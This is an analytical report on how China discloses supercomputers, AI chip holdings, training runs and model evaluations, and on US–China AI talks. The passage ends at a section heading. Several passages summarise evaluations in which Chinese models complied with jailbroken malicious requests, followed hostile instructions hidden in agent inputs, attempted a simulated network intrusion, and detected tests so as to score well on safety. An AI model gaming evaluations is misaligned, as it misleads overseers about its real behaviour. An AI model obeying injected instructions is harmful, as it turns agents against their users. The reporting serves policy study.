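Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports that Dongarra, after visiting a workshop in Beijing in 2023, speculated that China having the world's top computer might cause the United States to "take actions against China" and restrict technology further. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese researchers had also told him they were not permitted to submit. This is stronger evidence than his speculation, but still second-hand.

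An expert quoted in *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) suspected that the Taiwanese company TSMC was making the Chinese-designed chips. He thought that if China published the machines' real performance, the United States might stop TSMC from making them. If he was right, China would have feared that a good score would lead Washington to ask who made the chips.

The Next Platform suggested a less flattering motive. Frontier, an American machine due in 2022, was expected to sustain about 1.3 exaflops. By leaking that it had reached an exaflop first, China could claim the achievement without publishing a figure that Frontier would soon beat. This is a guess, but a country can stay quiet to protect its reputation as well as its supply of chips.

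China didn't hide the machines completely. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 appeared in research papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in scientific computing. One paper described a quantum simulation on OceanLight that used about 42 million cores and reached 4.4 exaflops at 16-bit precision. A foreign specialist could learn a good deal from this about how the machine worked. In 2022 Dongarra said of the missing machines that "we know they exist", but called their Linpack performance a mystery. Their builders seem to have been free to seek credit for the science, but not to enter the machines in an international performance ranking. China's own ranking of its top 100 supercomputers was no more open. It listed no exascale machine and identified 72 percent of its entries only as anonymous systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*.

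Absence from the TOP500 is weak evidence of secrecy on its own. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois also refuses to take part (The Next Platform, 2025), and most of the big American cloud companies don't enter their AI machines. China's case is different because it competed eagerly for years and then stopped, and its researchers told Dongarra they were not allowed to submit.

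### LineShine

In June 2026 China returned to the TOP500 supercomputer ranking with a machine that almost nobody had expected it to enter. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.198 exaflops, about a fifth faster than the American machine El Capitan, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine runs entirely on Chinese-designed general-purpose chips (CPUs) with extra circuitry for the arithmetic used in AI.

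LineShine did less well on a second, mixed-precision test, which is closer to AI work. Scientific computing usually stores each number in 64 bits, but AI developers can use 16 bits or fewer, which is less exact but much faster. The test lets machines do most of the work with these shorter numbers. LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops because its accelerators run much faster on shorter numbers.

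Dongarra (2026) inspected the machine and described it in detail in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, including its memory, its network and even its floor area of 333 square metres. He did not say who manufactured the processor or by what process, because the designers had not disclosed this. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* calls this the detail Washington would most want to know. Jon Peddie Research attributes the processor's design to Huawei, but nobody has confirmed this.

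China therefore published the machine's speed but not who supplied it, as one would expect if it were secretive mainly for fear of losing suppliers. This resembles Wu's view that China could safely disclose roughly how many warheads it has but should hide where they are.

### Four explanations for the return

One explanation is that China hides its supercomputers while they are vulnerable to American action and discloses them once they are not. A machine built from Chinese parts is less vulnerable because Washington can block fewer of its supplies. This would also explain why China was willing to enter TaihuLight in the Top500 list in 2016. But OceanLight and Tianhe-3 also used Chinese-designed processors, and China kept both off the list. The explanation holds only if their chips were made in a foreign factory and LineShine's were not, which is plausible but unproven.

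Disclosure also carried some risk. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California responded to LineShine by calling for tighter controls on the export and manufacture of CPUs for China, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. The processors also use an instruction set licensed from the British company Arm, so foreign governments still have some leverage over the machine.

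Prestige is another explanation. Addison Snell, who runs a research firm that follows the industry, told Reuters he was surprised that China had submitted the machine and wanted recognition, though its speed didn't surprise him. Scientists also used LineShine for 14 entries to the Gordon Bell competition. Prestige surely played some part, but China passed up the chance for a good deal of it in 2021, so something else must have changed.

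LineShine's designers told Dongarra that they felt free to submit it because they had built it without government funding. If that is right, the old restriction may still apply to every machine the state pays for.

Official documents make this account harder to accept. Shenzhen's list of major projects for 2026, *深圳市2026年重大项目清单*, puts the upgrade of the supercomputing centre under the city's science and technology bureau and a development company. Two years earlier, the city had published a plan, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*, to have 2 exaflops of supercomputing capacity at 64-bit precision by 2025, which is almost exactly what LineShine provides. Perhaps the city paid for the building and somebody else paid for the machine. But the local government evidently wanted such a machine and had announced its approximate speed before it started running.

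The last possibility is that Beijing has changed its policy and now wants its machines on the list. The November 2026 list gives this little support. LineShine kept first place, but TOP500 (2026) reported no other big system from China. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing. The number of Chinese machines fell to 18, against 163 American ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) picked out one newcomer as among the most interesting entries, a China Telecom cloud system that uses Chinese processors and AI accelerators. China Telecom is state-owned, so the restriction can't cover everything connected with the state.

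LineShine therefore looks more like an exception than a new policy. The first explanation accounts for the most, including the silence about who made the processor, but it is based on very few machines, and the funding rule could explain the missing machines just as well. Either way, China has been more flexible about disclosing computing capacity than warheads, for which it has never published a total, even a flattering one.

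LineShine also reveals very little about China's AI chips. Dongarra puts its theoretical peak at 11 exaflops at 16-bit precision, about what 11,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do. Epoch estimates that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so China disclosed a machine equal to about half a percent of its AI computing power. American companies are no more forthcoming in this ranking. Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the large cloud companies entered their systems.

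### Checking where a chip is

A declaration of chip holdings would be more useful if someone could check it. One method American politicians favour is location verification, in which the chip itself helps prove roughly where it is.

The usual proposal relies on signal delay. A computer in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. If the round trip lasts t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip can be no further away than

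d = v × t / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip licensed for use in Singapore answers a landmark there within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of that landmark. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer by fibre.

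A smuggler can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because the network might be congested. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key and uses it to answer from a computer in Singapore, and a disconnected chip won't answer at all. The method also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every location check.

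Signal delay usually locates a chip to a region, not a building, even with several landmarks, so it would not produce a useful list of targets for sabotage. It could still do China serious harm, because a chip sold to a Malaysian buyer and then smuggled to Shenzhen would no longer respond quickly, and investigators would know which buyer to question.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a House version followed. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips under export controls, and made exporters report chips that had been moved or tampered with. It did not require a way to switch chips off, though Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of its House sponsors, had earlier proposed that unlicensed chips be unable to start up.

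### The summons of Nvidia

The Chinese government responded before Congress had passed anything. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export controls then in force. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the security risks and hand over supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors for remote access or control. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had such functions.

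This shows only that Beijing objects to American devices inside its data centres, not that it would refuse to disclose its chips. If China declares a number, it decides how much to round it, when to release it and whether to release another the next year. A tracker in an American chip would report whatever Washington had designed it to report for as long as the chip ran. With a remote shutdown function, a rival could also disable the chip. Most governments, including those that publish a great deal about themselves, would reject such a function in important equipment.

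The two objections overlap because a Chinese engineer can't easily confirm that an American chip reports its location and does nothing else, so even a harmless location check requires trust in Nvidia and the US government. Optional software avoids part of this problem. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that customers could install to monitor their own chips, including their location. An owner who runs it controls the disclosure, but an owner with something to hide would not install it.

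The summons may also have had commercial motives. It came about two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales to China, and in the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. A security scare could steer buyers to Huawei. This also makes the episode poor evidence about whether China would resist disclosure. If China refused to let a neutral inspector count Huawei chips with equipment that both sides had examined, that would be much better evidence.

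### What China publishes

China already announces national totals for computing power, which it has never done for warheads. In October 2023 the industry ministry and other agencies set a target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with 35 percent of it for AI. Tao's figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025 seems at first to be far above that target.

It probably shows only that the units changed, because the target appears to count operations at 32-bit precision, while the later figure uses 16-bit precision. An H100 can do roughly 15 times as many operations per second at 16 bits as it can in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the same chips can produce two very different totals. Shenzhen's plan aimed for 14 exaflops of general computing at 32 bits, 25 of AI computing at 16 bits, and 2 of supercomputing at 64 bits, so adding the three figures together would be meaningless.

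A total in exaflops also doesn't reveal the number of chips, because 800,000 H100s and 1.6 million chips half as fast would give the same total. It doesn't show how many chips came from Nvidia or how they got to China. The Chinese government can therefore advertise a large total without giving Washington much help in enforcing US export controls.

Local governments are sometimes more open than Beijing. In its plan for 2022 to 2025, *湖南省算力支撑能力提升行动方案*, the Hunan provincial government said that the province had 3 exaflops and would have 10 by 2025. It named data centres in Changsha and set a target of 200 petaflops for supercomputing there, with an upgrade to the national supercomputing centre, which Washington had blacklisted in 2015. The province published this target at a time when Chinese scientists felt unable to send results to an international ranking.

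Officials probably publish these plans to attract investment and to show their superiors that they are meeting national goals. The figures are targets rather than measured capacity, and local officials have reason to exaggerate them. But the central government would not let provinces publish such figures if it regarded all computing capacity as secret.

### What outsiders can work out

Satellite images show large data centres along with their cooling equipment and electrical substations. An analyst can estimate a site's power use from these images, and then estimate how many chips that power could support. Epoch made such an estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger.

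LineShine, which draws 42.2 megawatts, gives a rough idea of how wrong an estimate based on power consumption can be. An analyst who knew only that figure, and allowed 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the cooling, would conclude that the building held about 30,000 H100s. At 16-bit precision, the machine matches about 11,000. The analyst would overestimate its value for AI almost threefold by assuming the wrong type of chip, which power consumption alone can't identify. LineShine is an unusual machine, and the error should be smaller for a site built for AI.

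Customs records can help track chips that cross borders. A mismatch between Malaysian exports and Chinese imports of servers pointed to a smuggling route worth billions of dollars. But customs records don't show where a server went after it reached China, and smugglers may label servers as something else.

Company filings show how much firms spend. Alibaba, for example, said in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That covers buildings and networks as well as chips, and some of it may go to data centres outside China. An analyst can still use such figures to check an estimate from satellite images, because a company's budget limits how many chips it can buy.

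### How much is left to hide

| Subject | What outsiders already know | What silence still protects |
|---|---|---|
| National total | An official figure and rough outside estimates | How much of it China smuggled in |
| Largest data centres | Location and approximate power use | Which chips are inside |
| Smaller data centres | Some names and targets in local plans | Most of their hardware |
| Chinese chip production | Outside estimates and company announcements | Which factories make which chips, and how many work |
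| Chips rented abroad | Very little | Almost everything |
| Military holdings | Very little | Almost everything |

A rounded national total is no longer much of a secret, since China announces a version of it and foreign researchers estimate it independently. Exchanging totals with Washington would still require more of China than its current announcements do, because the two governments would first have to agree on what to count. Beijing now chooses how precise its figure is and can leave out smuggled chips. A total that covered every advanced chip, in H100 equivalents, would help Washington estimate the smuggling far more than the 788 exaflops figure does.

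Secrets about where the chips came from are much more valuable. LineShine's designers, for example, published almost everything about their machine except who made its processor. Beijing may not know all of these secrets itself, so it would have to get an honest count from its own companies before it could declare its chip holdings.

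## Disclosing training runs and evaluation results

Chinese AI companies often explain how they trained their best models and let anyone download them, whereas no country publishes instructions for building its best warheads. The comparison with warheads is therefore weakest for training runs and evaluation results. Most of this disclosure comes from companies that want customers and recognition, and the government has only recently begun to discuss limiting it.

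### When DeepSeek published its numbers

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, was unusually open about its V3 model in December 2024. It wrote in its technical report that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) later used the GPU-hour figure as an example in automated fact-checking. DeepSeek put the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and warned that this left out earlier research and experiments.

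The next year, in a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek put the computing cost of one late stage of training at about $294,000. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares this with outside estimates of $79 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The comparison favors DeepSeek because it sets one stage against whole training runs, which is partly why the figure was worth publishing for DeepSeek. In 2023, OpenAI had refused to disclose GPT-4's hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety.

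Other Chinese developers also gave chip counts. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2,016 H800s for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and between 1,500 and 2,500 for a MiniMax model.

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 export controls while serving Chinese customers, and the United States did not block it until October 2023. A company that said it owned H800s was therefore not admitting to anything illegal.

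### More about design, less about hardware

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next major model, gives many details about how engineers built it. DeepSeek trained the larger version, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The report lists the training settings and describes two fixes for recurring instability during training. But its chapters on infrastructure and initial training don't give the number of chips, the GPU-hours or the cost. They say that DeepSeek tested one piece of software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but that doesn't show which chips it used to train the model.

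Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has also become more guarded, at least in its announcements. *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 15.5 trillion training tokens, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gave about 15 trillion for a further stage of training on text and images. *Kimi K3* (2026), the July post that launched the company's largest model, gave neither the number of training tokens nor the training hardware. Moonshot did claim in the post that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, which promotes its engineers' skill without revealing how many chips they had.

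Moonshot followed the launch with a 47-page technical report and, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the code for three important parts of the system, including the software that coordinates the chips during training. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that K3 uses several of DeepSeek's published methods and improves on some of them. Chinese companies benefit from each other's openness about design, which gives them a reason to stay open.

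Alibaba was never as open about hardware as DeepSeek. Its 2025 report on Qwen3 gave the number of training tokens (36 trillion) but not the number of chips, and the company keeps some of its models closed.

| Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chips, time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 H800s, 2.788 million GPU-hours, $5.6 million |
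| Kimi K2, 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | H800s, but no number |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | None in the training chapters |
| Kimi K3 launch post, 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

DeepSeek and Moonshot have therefore disclosed more about design and software but less about hardware, time and cost. China similarly stopped reporting its civilian plutonium around the time the figures might have become revealing. But the two companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to hide their costs from competitors, as the leading American companies were already doing. We can't tell from a few releases which motive mattered more.

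### From a training run to a chip count

An outsider can estimate how much computation a training run took without knowing anything about the chips. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, where active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about three times as many as V3. This estimate leaves out the later stages of training. It is just below 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks and gives its developer extra duties.

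The number of operations also depends on how many chips the company used and for how long. Suppose it has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 percent of this speed, and that training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

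Anyone who knows the total and the duration can run the calculation backwards. If C is the total number of operations, s is the top speed of one chip, u is the fraction of that speed it achieves and T is the duration in seconds, the number of chips is

N = C / (s × u × T)

The reader has to guess u, but a wrong guess changes the estimate only moderately. If the chips ran at 50 percent of their top speed, the company needed 80,000 chips, and at 30 percent it needed about 133,000. So even if a declaration doesn't mention chips, a reader can use it to estimate how many the company has in its largest cluster.

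This is only a minimum for the company's holdings, because it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI has tried to estimate from MiniMax's and Z.ai's financial disclosures how much they spend on computing beyond their final training runs.

DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply that each H800 ran at about a third of its top speed at 16-bit precision, which is plausible. Readers don't know how long V4-Pro's training run lasted. If its chips matched V3's, DeepSeek would have needed about 11,000 of them for a 30-day run, but only 3,800 for a 90-day run.

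The type of chip also matters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train the Korean model on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, these chips would do about as much computation as Kimi K2's training needed. Doing that work in the same time with H800s would take about 1,400 chips. The Korean developers could publish their numbers without worry because their country can buy B200s legally.

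A company that publishes a model's weights cannot hide the model's size, which is part of this calculation, but it can still hide its chips, data and training time. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted that Moonshot did not disclose the number of active parameters when it launched K3. Ten days later Moonshot released the model's files, which allowed *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) to describe the design layer by layer and give the number of active parameters as 104 billion.

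### Evidence for American investigators

Hardware details have become more sensitive because Washington could subtract the chips a company could have bought legally from the number it disclosed and estimate how many were smuggled or rented abroad, as it could with a national total. Naming a chip that Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China would be worse, since that would be evidence against the company and perhaps its supplier. Disclosing the location of a rented data centre could also help Washington enforce its November 2026 rule on chips that serve Chinese companies abroad.

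Training data are sensitive because American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from leading American models. They want the government to penalize companies that do this.

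Distillation is also a normal technique. DeepSeek trained separate models for subjects such as mathematics and coding and then distilled them into V4, and Moonshot did the same for K3 with nine models. An honest list of training data would therefore include a lot of AI-written text, and the important question would be whose AI wrote it. A company that had copied an American model would have to admit it or lie, and even a company that hadn't would find it hard to prove that none of its data came from an American model.

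Evaluation results may also offer clues about the training data. K3 did much worse on hacking tests than on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, or training on another model's answers, could explain this. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so anyone copying Claude's answers would collect few good examples. This is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot may have put little effort into K3's hacking ability. Two months later, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released an open-weight model that reportedly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete hacking tools. So even if distillation did hold K3 back, Chinese developers can get around the problem.

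### Tests that need no permission

The developer of an open-weight model can't refuse a test, see the questions or take the model back afterwards. A tester can also remove the model's safeguards to see what it would do without them. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's first large study, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

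The safety results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also hid hostile instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a task. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models.

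CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The July 2026 test of K3 shows that outsiders can sometimes evaluate a model without its weights. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published their results a week after the launch, before Moonshot had released the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few tests.

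*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes a test in which AI models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the top American models averaged 76 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. The American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

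The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so real companies should be harder to break into.

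These comparisons are not quite like for like, because CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which requires the companies' help. Washington can measure the best public Chinese models and the best American ones, while Beijing can easily measure only the versions that American companies let the public use. So a reciprocal exchange of evaluation results for public models would give Beijing information it doesn't have.

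On the five-level scale, China has declared nothing in these cases. But American officials already know more about China's best open models than they would learn from a declaration they couldn't check. Refusing to disclose therefore hides very little about an open-weight model, unlike a refusal to declare warheads, which keeps their number secret.

### How China has responded

Chinese companies have been surprisingly willing to admit that they are behind. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the model trails the best American ones by about three to six months on reasoning tests. Moonshot said in its launch post that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Both companies volunteered this, though alongside results that made their models look good. China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) shows that state media also publicise flattering foreign comparisons.

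This counts against the idea that the weaker side always hides its weakness. A company a few months behind can still sell a cheaper product that customers can modify, and users would quickly discover any exaggeration.

Chinese experts are more worried about what Americans would do with the tests. They have some reason to worry, because NIST published the 2025 DeepSeek study with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick also used the study to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A Chinese official who believed in the "dilemma of transparency", in which Washington asks for information to discredit China, would see this as proof.

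Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial US–China talks, reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations could be used to spy on Chinese companies and government data. They are likely to reject a "white-box" inspection, in which the tester examines a model's parameters, code or training data. A "black-box" test, in which the tester only asks the model questions, is more acceptable but harder for the other side to rely on.

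The objection to white-box testing is weaker for an open-weight model, whose parameters are already public. Its training data and internal code are still secret, and any evidence of distillation would be there. According to aisafetychina, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety. Exchanging methods would avoid most of these problems because neither side would have to reveal its models' scores.

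### Chinese tests for dangerous abilities

Chinese organisations also publish tests of AI models' dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, released a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risks it considered intolerable.

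No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. Concordia AI has since run its own regular tests of Chinese and foreign models. China therefore has no general rule against publishing such results, even when they are mildly alarming and concern Chinese companies. But the 2025 results came from models much weaker than today's, so they were easier to publish than a finding that a Chinese model had crossed a red line would be.

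American companies usually publish results like these in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its risks. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. California now requires large developers to publish some of this information.

Chinese companies publish less about dangerous abilities when they launch a model. Moonshot's launch post for K3 lists 35 scores, none of them for hacking or weapons. DeepSeek's V4 report has sections on Chinese writing, search and office work, but none on safety. DeepSeek did add a safety assessment to the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper and rated the model's built-in safety as moderate.

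System cards are selective too, since the company chooses most of the tests and can leave out details that would help an attacker. They belong at the third level of the scale, along with missile parades, although they contain more bad news than a parade does. Chinese companies also have to register public AI services with the authorities, who look closely at content, so Beijing may have test results that the public doesn't see.

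Even a full exchange of safety results would be harder to interpret now than a year ago, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will get a misleadingly good safety score. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. In one test, V4-Pro's output described the scenario as probably fictional.

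### Published, unreleased and military models

Beijing has little to gain from secrecy about a released commercial model, especially an open-weight one, because foreigners can measure what it can do and the developer usually wants them to. The government could try to stop a company from handing over training data or internal test results, but refusing to discuss the model's abilities would be mostly symbolic.

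Only the developer can test an unreleased model. The Straits Times reported that the limits on foreign access Beijing was considering in July 2026 could also cover unreleased models. In meetings that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, officials also discussed making leaks or thefts of AI technology an offence under national security law. Two months earlier, Chinese legal experts had proposed a system in which basic open-source tools would need only to be registered, while the most sensitive models would never become public.

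If Beijing adopted such rules, evaluation results for the restricted models would become much more like warhead numbers, because an employee who shared them might be committing a crime and outsiders would have no copy to test. But Moonshot still published K3's weights later that month, after the meetings, and DeepSeek released another technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), in September. The rules China proposed in October also exempt technology that developers have already published.

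Washington would not easily share the same results in return, since it has its own reasons to hide how good unreleased American models are. If it withheld those results, a Chinese refusal would not count as resistance in the sense used here.

Military and intelligence AI systems are the closest match to the nuclear case, because the government controls them and knowing how they perform could help an enemy defeat them. Public tests of open-weight models give a rough minimum for these systems' capabilities, since the army can download those models too. But the tests don't show what a model could do after training on secret data, or with access to classified information about a target's weaknesses.

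The boundary between commercial and military models is in dispute. Zhipu is on the US trade blacklist, and the House report has an annex on the company and the Cyberspace Force of China's military. Washington might not believe Beijing if it said that a company's model was purely commercial, but treating the model as military would confirm the accusation of military ties.

### Which result would do the most damage

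A low capability score seems to do the least harm. DeepSeek and Moonshot openly say they are behind, and a company can improve on a low score with its next model. It may still hurt China as a whole, because Washington can cite it as evidence that export controls work.

A poor safety score gives foreign governments a reason to ban a model and customers a reason to avoid it. But the commercial damage to DeepSeek does not seem to have lasted. Fourteen months after CAISI published the 94 percent figure, the House committees found that American businesses were widely using Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to modify and nearly as good as the best models. Safeguards also matter less in a model whose users can remove them. A poor safety score would hurt a company more if it wanted to sell to banks or hospitals.

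A high hacking score is probably the most damaging result for the company that gets it. American officials responded calmly to K3's weak safeguards when its hacking ability was well below the American level. Zhipu's September model, which NIST considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, alarmed them much more. The House committees cite it as evidence that Chinese models are no longer safely behind. They also describe attacks on several large South Korean banks. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

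Such a score could also lead Beijing to restrict the model. Chinese officials worry that Washington could use Mythos against China, so they would probably also worry about a Chinese equivalent that criminals can download.

A high hacking score has some advantages for the Chinese government, though. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said China needs its own Mythos. Proof that it had one would strengthen its position in talks. Geopolitechs argues that Washington has become more interested in AI talks partly because China may soon have such models. Publishing the score would not weaken the models as weapons, provided the government kept the software flaws they had found secret. An attack that depends on a secret flaw stops working once the victim repairs the flaw, so a list of flaws is far more sensitive than a score.

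The hacking ability of any released model is also becoming hard to hide. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, as of late 2025, every model tested on one difficult hacking benchmark had scored zero. By July 2026, K3 had solved some of the tasks, and Irregular, a private company, had measured this without Beijing's help. To keep such a score secret, China would have to stop its companies from releasing the model, and they would lose the foreign users they have gained by releasing open weights.

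## What China has accepted and refused in AI talks since 2024

Chinese companies publish a lot about their models, but they don't speak for their government. China's official talks with the United States are better evidence of what Beijing would disclose. People who expect China to resist AI disclosure assume that Beijing thinks disclosure would expose a weakness and help Washington exploit it. If they are right, Chinese officials should refuse when Americans ask for data. The public accounts of the talks record no such refusal. But they also record no request for chip counts, details of training runs or evaluation results, so the lack of a refusal doesn't show that China would agree.

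### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which compares what the two governments published about the meeting, reports that the Chinese delegation objected strongly to US restrictions on China's AI industry, including export controls on chips. McGuire's story of Chinese diplomats complaining about chip controls therefore doesn't rest only on American accounts. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", as Xu and Yang (2024) reported, but it produced no joint statement or project. China had explained its policies, which is the second of the five levels of disclosure.

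Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more critical of the American delegation than McGuire is, arguing that generalists ran the talks and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". McGuire isn't a neutral judge of the delegation, because his former employer, the National Security Council, helped lead it.

China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge of the delegation in Geneva, not its arms control department. This counts against another of McGuire's claims, that Beijing will treat limits on AI as arms control. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the talks mostly as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had once used climate talks. But nobody in Geneva was proposing a limit on AI, so the ministry had little reason to put arms control officials in charge.

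In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. Yet in late August, after the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi met the US national security adviser Jake Sullivan, the Chinese government indicated that a second round of AI talks would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The dispute over Taiwan was still unresolved, so Beijing was evidently treating AI talks differently from nuclear talks. Perhaps it thought that cancelling the AI talks would put less pressure on Washington than suspending the nuclear ones.

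The second round didn't take place before President Biden left office, and the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. China doesn't seem to be mostly to blame. Asia Society says the channel ended with the change of government in Washington, and Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about reviving it.

### Lima, November 2024

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control decisions about using nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) that this "important consensus" drew a clear red line.

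China gave up very little by agreeing. Neither government has to describe its command systems, and neither can check whether the other is complying. Probably neither had planned to let a computer start a nuclear war. The agreement is a statement of policy, much like China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In July 2026 Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding about AI between the two countries.

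### Beijing, May 2026

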